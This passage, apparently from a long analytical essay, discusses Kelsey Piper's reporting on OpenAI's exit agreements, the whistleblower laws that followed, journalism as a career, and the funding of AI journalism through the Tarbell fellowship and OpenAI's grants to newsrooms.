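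Senator Chuck Grassley took up the matter on 1 August, citing the SEC complaint, the open letter and The Washington Post, but not Vox (Grassley, 2024). In May 2025 he introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), and Brian Schatz, one of the five senators who had cited Piper, co-sponsored it. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, but its explanation does not credit Piper either. The bill would let workers who suffer retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay. It had not left committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

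Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, developers of the largest AI models may not stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). Time (2025) connected these protections to the restrictive agreements at OpenAI and other companies. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced the bill to an earlier one that the governor vetoed and to the expert group he then convened. So the law is linked to Piper's articles mostly by timing and subject.

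The law is also fairly narrow. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two companies publicly known to be covered, OpenAI and xAI. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, legislators removed protections for outside organisations that test AI models, and companies can still silence them with nondisclosure agreements.

### A scoop compared with an explainer

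In 2019 Piper praised articles that explain important problems whether or not they are in the news. The OpenAI articles, by contrast, were a scoop, and they had a visible result within a week. Kwon's team may have noticed the provision beforehand, but OpenAI was still pressing people to sign that spring, and it backed down only after Vox published. The effects of her 2018 explainer on AI risk are much less clear.

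The result was visible, but its importance for AI risk depends on what former employees know and are now free to tell. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* noted that even Kokotajlo had little safety information the world needed, and that most of the criticism of OpenAI was about the agreements themselves. Platformer likewise found the specific allegations around the June letter thin, although other agreements still limited what the letter's signatories could say. The main benefit may come later, if someone sees something dangerous at an AI company and can talk about it after leaving. Former employees have at least criticised OpenAI openly in the 2025 court brief.

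80,000 Hours' career guide *Journalism* expresses doubt about investigative reporting as a way to do good, because investigative reporters look for exciting and newsworthy facts, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Piper's OpenAI story partly supports this. It spread because of a threat to take people's money, which she thought would have been objectionable at any tech company. She also couldn't have planned on getting the leaked documents.

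But she could choose which company to watch, and she chose OpenAI for the reason she had given in 2019, that AI was important and few reporters took it seriously. The same guide recommends building a beat, a subject that a reporter knows deeply. Hers turned out to be essential, because a reporter without that knowledge could have read the same documents and missed their significance. When she read that employees would keep their vested equity as payment for signing, she knew that OpenAI had broken a norm many people in tech consider almost sacred. She also understood tender offers well enough to see why Altman's first apology was hollow.

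Piper had to explain all this to readers who had never owned startup shares, so the second article is partly an explainer. Reporters can build their careers around an important subject and be ready when a source comes forward, even though they can't easily set out to find the most important fact in the world.

### Hostility between reporters and technology companies

Piper and McKenzie, who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe, also discussed the complaint that reporters treat technology companies as enemies. McKenzie says companies and reporters once had an understanding that if a company confirmed a mistake off the record, fixed it and accepted a critical article, it could expect a fair hearing when it had good news. He thinks this broke down after the 2016 election, when news outlets greatly exaggerated how much the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done with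 Facebook data. Now, he says, a press officer who proposes such an arrangement risks having the reporter publish the proposal.

The writer Matthew Yglesias had publicly claimed that The New York Times directed its staff to cover the tech industry critically. Piper told McKenzie that several former Times employees had described a similar message to her, that the aim of tech reporting was to find things to hold companies to account for. She thought this crossed a line, but she acknowledged that former employees can be disgruntled and said that others at the paper had told her they'd felt no such pressure.

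Piper attributed the hostility mostly to money. As advertising revenue fell, fewer reporters had time to learn a technical subject, and many had to produce too many stories to report them well. Social media also let companies reach the public without journalists, so the two sides needed each other less. She wanted people to respond to bad journalists by looking for good ones instead of giving up on journalism.

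Piper thought the breakdown had hurt OpenAI too. Before the first article came out, she had emailed the company exactly what she had found and asked to see the agreement. She said that five years earlier she would probably have got at least an off-the-record comment, and OpenAI might have corrected the policy before the story was published.

That may be too generous. OpenAI had been steering departing employees away from email, so it had reasons to ignore Piper that had nothing to do with The New York Times. But her approach is a good answer to the complaint about hostility. She told OpenAI what she would report, published the documents, and called its decision to release former employees "a huge step forward" while listing what it still had to fix. Her reporting was tougher on OpenAI than most hostile coverage, though The Nation later accused her of boosting tech.

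## Entering AI journalism and the dispute over who pays for it

Piper had followed OpenAI for about six years when she reported on its exit agreements, and few newsrooms will pay someone to learn a subject for that long. Donors who worry about AI now fund some of the openings for people who want to do similar work, and OpenAI has complained about one of the results.

### Piper's own route

In the 2019 interview, Piper recommended journalism to people who already write well and quickly. She thought practice helped a lot but that most professional writers had an aptitude to begin with, whereas she had seen plenty of people with no background in programming teach themselves to a professional level. She also said that deep knowledge of a subject could set a candidate apart, and that the job was more social than she had expected. She used to hate phone calls and wished a college class had made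 her do ten a day.

Piper practiced writing on Tumblr. Some members of her student group at Stanford started blogs about effective altruism, and she kept going after the others lost interest. She was "practically failing out of college" at the time and relied on the place where people valued her ideas. She soon found that preaching to readers who had come for something else didn't work, and that she did better when she joined the arguments they were already having.

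At Triplebyte, Piper wrote up technical interviews, describing what made each software engineer talented and which roles would suit them. The job taught her to write a lot every day. She thought this route might suit others, because industry has more writing jobs and pays enough to build up savings before taking a journalist's salary. Vox then paid her $65,000 a year, though she had no experience in journalism. That was more than she would have predicted, but she told Wiblin and Harris that most people with the necessary skills could earn twice as much elsewhere.

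She also warned about long, unpredictable hours. Her editor told her not to work at weekends, but she often did. She said there are "definitely more good writers than jobs for good writers," so competition was fierce, especially for applicants without a following or some expertise.

Her route would be hard to repeat because Vox happened to be hiring for a section about the ideas she had spent years blogging about. The alternatives she discussed are probably more useful to most people than her example. Freelancing rarely pays a living wage, but she knew more effective altruists who had reached big audiences that way than as staff journalists. She thought the same skills would also suit research, evaluating grants, or writing for an organisation that wants articles on an important subject.

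### Moving into journalism from another field

Michelle Hutchinson had assumed that people should enter journalism young and as generalists. After the interview, she wondered about someone with a PhD and some years in policy moving to an outlet like Vox to write about their specialty. Wiblin liked the idea because it answers a common doubt about journalism as a way to do good, which is that a new graduate's article on AI may be no better than what people would have read otherwise. An article by an expert would probably be better than what it replaced.

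Keiran Harris pointed out that experts wouldn't change careers unless there were jobs for them, and Vox seemed to be the only place offering any. Hutchinson suggested preparing without much effort by writing a few posts over a few days to see whether you enjoy it. This takes much less work than keeping up a blog.

80,000 Hours now rates journalism "Sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. Its career guide says that journalism could be the best option for some people, but that influential jobs are scarce and the pay is low. It also argues that much of the work achieves very little. For instance, reporters race to name a presidential candidate's running mate a day before the official announcement, though readers gain almost nothing from hearing early.

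According to the guide, people with technical skills relevant to a pressing problem probably have better options outside journalism, which is also a problem for Hutchinson's suggestion. Someone who understands AI systems well enough to explain them can often work on making them safer instead. The suggestion makes more sense for people who know AI policy or economics, or who are much better at writing than at research.

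American reporters earned a median of $48,370 in 2021, when there were about 47,100 of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would shrink by 9% by 2031, but that there would still be about 4,900 openings a year. Search engines also send publishers fewer readers than they used to. This particularly hurts explainers, because many of their readers find them by typing a question into a search engine.

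All this makes grants more important. Piper said in 2019 that she could imagine foundations paying for more journalism jobs like hers within ten years. This happened in about three years.

### How the Tarbell fellowship works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays for reporters to cover AI at established news outlets. According to 80,000 Hours, its fellowship began at Training for Good, an organisation that came out of effective altruism.

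The fellowship lasts a year. In June, fellows start a full-time remote course on AI and journalism that includes guest lectures and graded assignments, and then they meet in person for a week. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, which can sometimes keep them for another year. Applicants take a work test, and Tarbell interviews them before the newsrooms do. Past hosts include CBS News, Time, MIT Technology Review and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*.

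For 2027–28, fellows will earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, will earn up to $135,000. Talking Biz News gave a range of $60,000 to $80,000 for ordinary fellows a year earlier. The programme accepts experts in other subjects as well as journalists, so it offers the kind of job that Harris thought was missing. Tarbell can seldom arrange visas, so the programme is less help to people who need one.

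The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell planned to have 20 in 2026, according to its Manifund fundraising appeal, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Its profile on another donation site, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, reports that Tarbell has supported more than 50 journalists and that 42% of former fellows have journalism jobs at leading outlets.

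Those figures are hard to interpret. Many fellows won their places against strong competition and might have found good jobs anyway, and some of the other 58% may be doing useful reporting at smaller outlets. Mowshowitz, who wrote the long commentary on OpenAI's exit agreements, wondered in a November 2025 review reproduced by Manifund whether people entering AI journalism need fellowships, since he never has trouble finding tech reporting to write about. He still thought the money per person was small and that Tarbell could use more funding.

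Mowshowitz is right that AI no longer lacks coverage. The case for the fellowship now depends on whether its three months of training and nine months on one beat give newsrooms better reporters than they would otherwise have. The published results don't show whether they do.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute was one of Tarbell's donors.

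OpenAI complained privately to NBC. The company was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

OpenAI declined to comment. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said that fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy and that Tarbell never directs coverage. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the story "instead of addressing the factual findings". NBC offered no defence on the record. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that each outlet's own editors supervise the fellows, but they wouldn't discuss it publicly.

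OpenAI was right about the disclosure. When a reporter writes about a company's dispute with a campaign group, readers should know if the group helps pay the reporter's salary, and NBC should have told them from the start. But the omission isn't evidence that anything in the story was false.

The Future of Life Institute was also a small donor. Manifund's database of AI safety grants records roughly $26 million given to Tarbell, of which $150,000, or about 0.6%, came from the institute. (The total runs into 2026, so the institute's share may have been higher when the story came out.) About 89% came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker that Dylan Matthews joined. Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Those ties are arguably more important for a story critical of OpenAI, but the disclosure, as Tani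 describes it, dealt with the institute.

Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said the organisation has no involvement in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Her move shows how small this field is, though it doesn't prove that anyone influenced anything. An expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

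### The wider criticism of Tarbell

Around the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects and argued that donors were paying to amplify their own concerns.

The evidence for this is weak. The articles the review lists cover deepfakes, cheating, biased models, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Almost any AI reporter would write about these, and the review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets. It found some positive stories, but objected that the same fellows often wrote negative ones too, which is what one would expect from an impartial reporter.

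Its point about money is better. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. When a newsroom is cutting jobs, outside money can help determine which subjects keep their reporters, even if nobody outside the newsroom sees a draft.

Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he thought editors might want to be wary of reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, because public trust in the media was so low. Semafor, his employer, had taken on a fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

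### Piper's rules for donors

In 2019, Wiblin asked Piper whether a listener could give Vox $100,000 or $200,000 to hire someone to write about factory farming. She suspected Vox would find a way. In her view, a donor can pay for a reporter to cover a subject but can't ask for articles about how evil factory farming is, because that would be sponsored content. Readers also have to know who paid. Every Future Perfect article named the Rockefeller Foundation, and when Piper wrote about foundations, she tried to mention that one of them was paying her salary.

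Wiblin added that advertisers have agendas too. Piper hadn't thought of the comparison, and it made her feel better about grants. She preferred a foundation that pays for a year of coverage in advance to a system that rewards whatever most people click on.

Nonprofit newsrooms follow a similar rule. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* includes a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News that lets donors support coverage of particular topics while the newsroom keeps full authority over what it publishes.

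Tarbell seems to follow the first of Piper's rules, because neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner found a case of the centre or its donors ordering or changing a story. Its record on disclosure is weaker. It names donors who give more than $10,000, but only asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). It could make disclosure a condition of getting a fellow, which would have saved NBC some embarrassment.

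Piper later set a stricter standard for her own section, saying that Future Perfect would probably refuse direct money from Open Philanthropy. The Argument, where she now works, accepted $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", the Washington Examiner reported. The Examiner mentioned the grant alongside later articles in The Argument criticizing AI companies. But the grant was for other subjects, so it's weak evidence that the funder was buying coverage of AI.

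### Influence over subjects and people

Piper's rules prevent donors from controlling a story, but not from influencing which subjects get reporters. If a donor pays for 16 people to cover AI and nobody to cover housing, readers will see more about AI, even if every editor is independent. Piper wanted this kind of influence because she thought the market neglected important subjects. Anyone who approved of Rockefeller's grant to Vox can't object to Tarbell just because donors influence which subjects get covered.

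But Rockefeller paid for only one section of one site, with its name on every article, while Tarbell's fellows work at many outlets at once. A reader who sees worrying stories about AI in Time, The Guardian and NBC may assume that their editors independently decided the subject deserved more attention, when the same donor may have helped pay for the coverage at all three.

Donors can also influence coverage through the choice of reporters. Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on ideology. But in an earlier call for applications, it described the ideal candidate as someone concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In the next one, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it instead sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The new wording is fairer to people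 who aren't very worried about those risks, but Tarbell posted the call on the EA Forum, where many readers are very worried about them.

A programme that selects people who already care about AI risk doesn't need to tell them what to write. Piper could not easily object to selecting them this way, since she doubted that an AI desk would do any good without people from effective altruism. Her critics can fairly argue that a newsroom staffed this way will tend to share its donors' views about what matters, and that naming the donor under each article only partly solves this problem.

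Tarbell also has its own publication, Transformer, which states some core views about AI and says it wants a range of opinions beyond them. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the main funder. Readers can at least see that Transformer has a position, which is harder to tell from a Tarbell fellow's article in a general newspaper.

### Larger grants, and OpenAI's own money

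Despite the dispute, Tarbell announced in October 2026 that it would give newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The grants include $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR. According to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, the fund's priorities include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, as well as AI's "transformative potential".

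Tarbell's earlier grants were between $1,000 and $20,000, totaling about $400,000 over four years. The new ones will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell at Platformer without any interference. But a newsroom can carry on after losing one fellow, while a reporting team that depends on a $500,000 grant may close if the donor leaves, and its editors know what the donor would like without being told.

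Tarbell itself returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund after the site hired Sam Bankman-Fried's former associate Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. Tarbell could easily give up that sum, but it couldn't run the fellowship without Coefficient Giving's money.

OpenAI is also a major donor to journalism. It has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times as much as Microsoft or Google has, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Tarbell has received about $25 million since it started.

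Much of OpenAI's money goes through the American Journalism Project, whose funding it renewed in July 2026, and the Lenfest Institute. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together promised Lenfest $10 million, half of it in credits for their own products, to help local news organisations adopt AI. The cash paid for each participating organisation to employ an AI fellow for two years. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) named the first five organisations. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that OpenAI, without Microsoft, added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026.

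The Lenfest grants pay newsrooms to use AI, while Tarbell's pay them to report on it. OpenAI therefore isn't paying for coverage of a particular subject, let alone a particular conclusion, so the Lenfest programme easily meets Piper's first rule. The risk is that a local paper that depends on OpenAI for both staff and software has a reason to criticise the company less. The credits also get its journalists used to OpenAI's products.

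Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, doesn't think newsrooms should vet donors for their politics. If they refuse some, readers may doubt that they can cover those people fairly, and may think they endorse the rest. He doesn't question how newsrooms are spending OpenAI's money either, but he urges them to be clear-eyed about a company that has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. (He discloses that both intermediaries are occasional clients of his.)

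The Seattle Times was one of the first papers in the Lenfest programme and is now also a Tarbell partner newsroom. By the standard OpenAI applied to NBC, a Tarbell fellow at the paper who writes about OpenAI should disclose both sources of funding.
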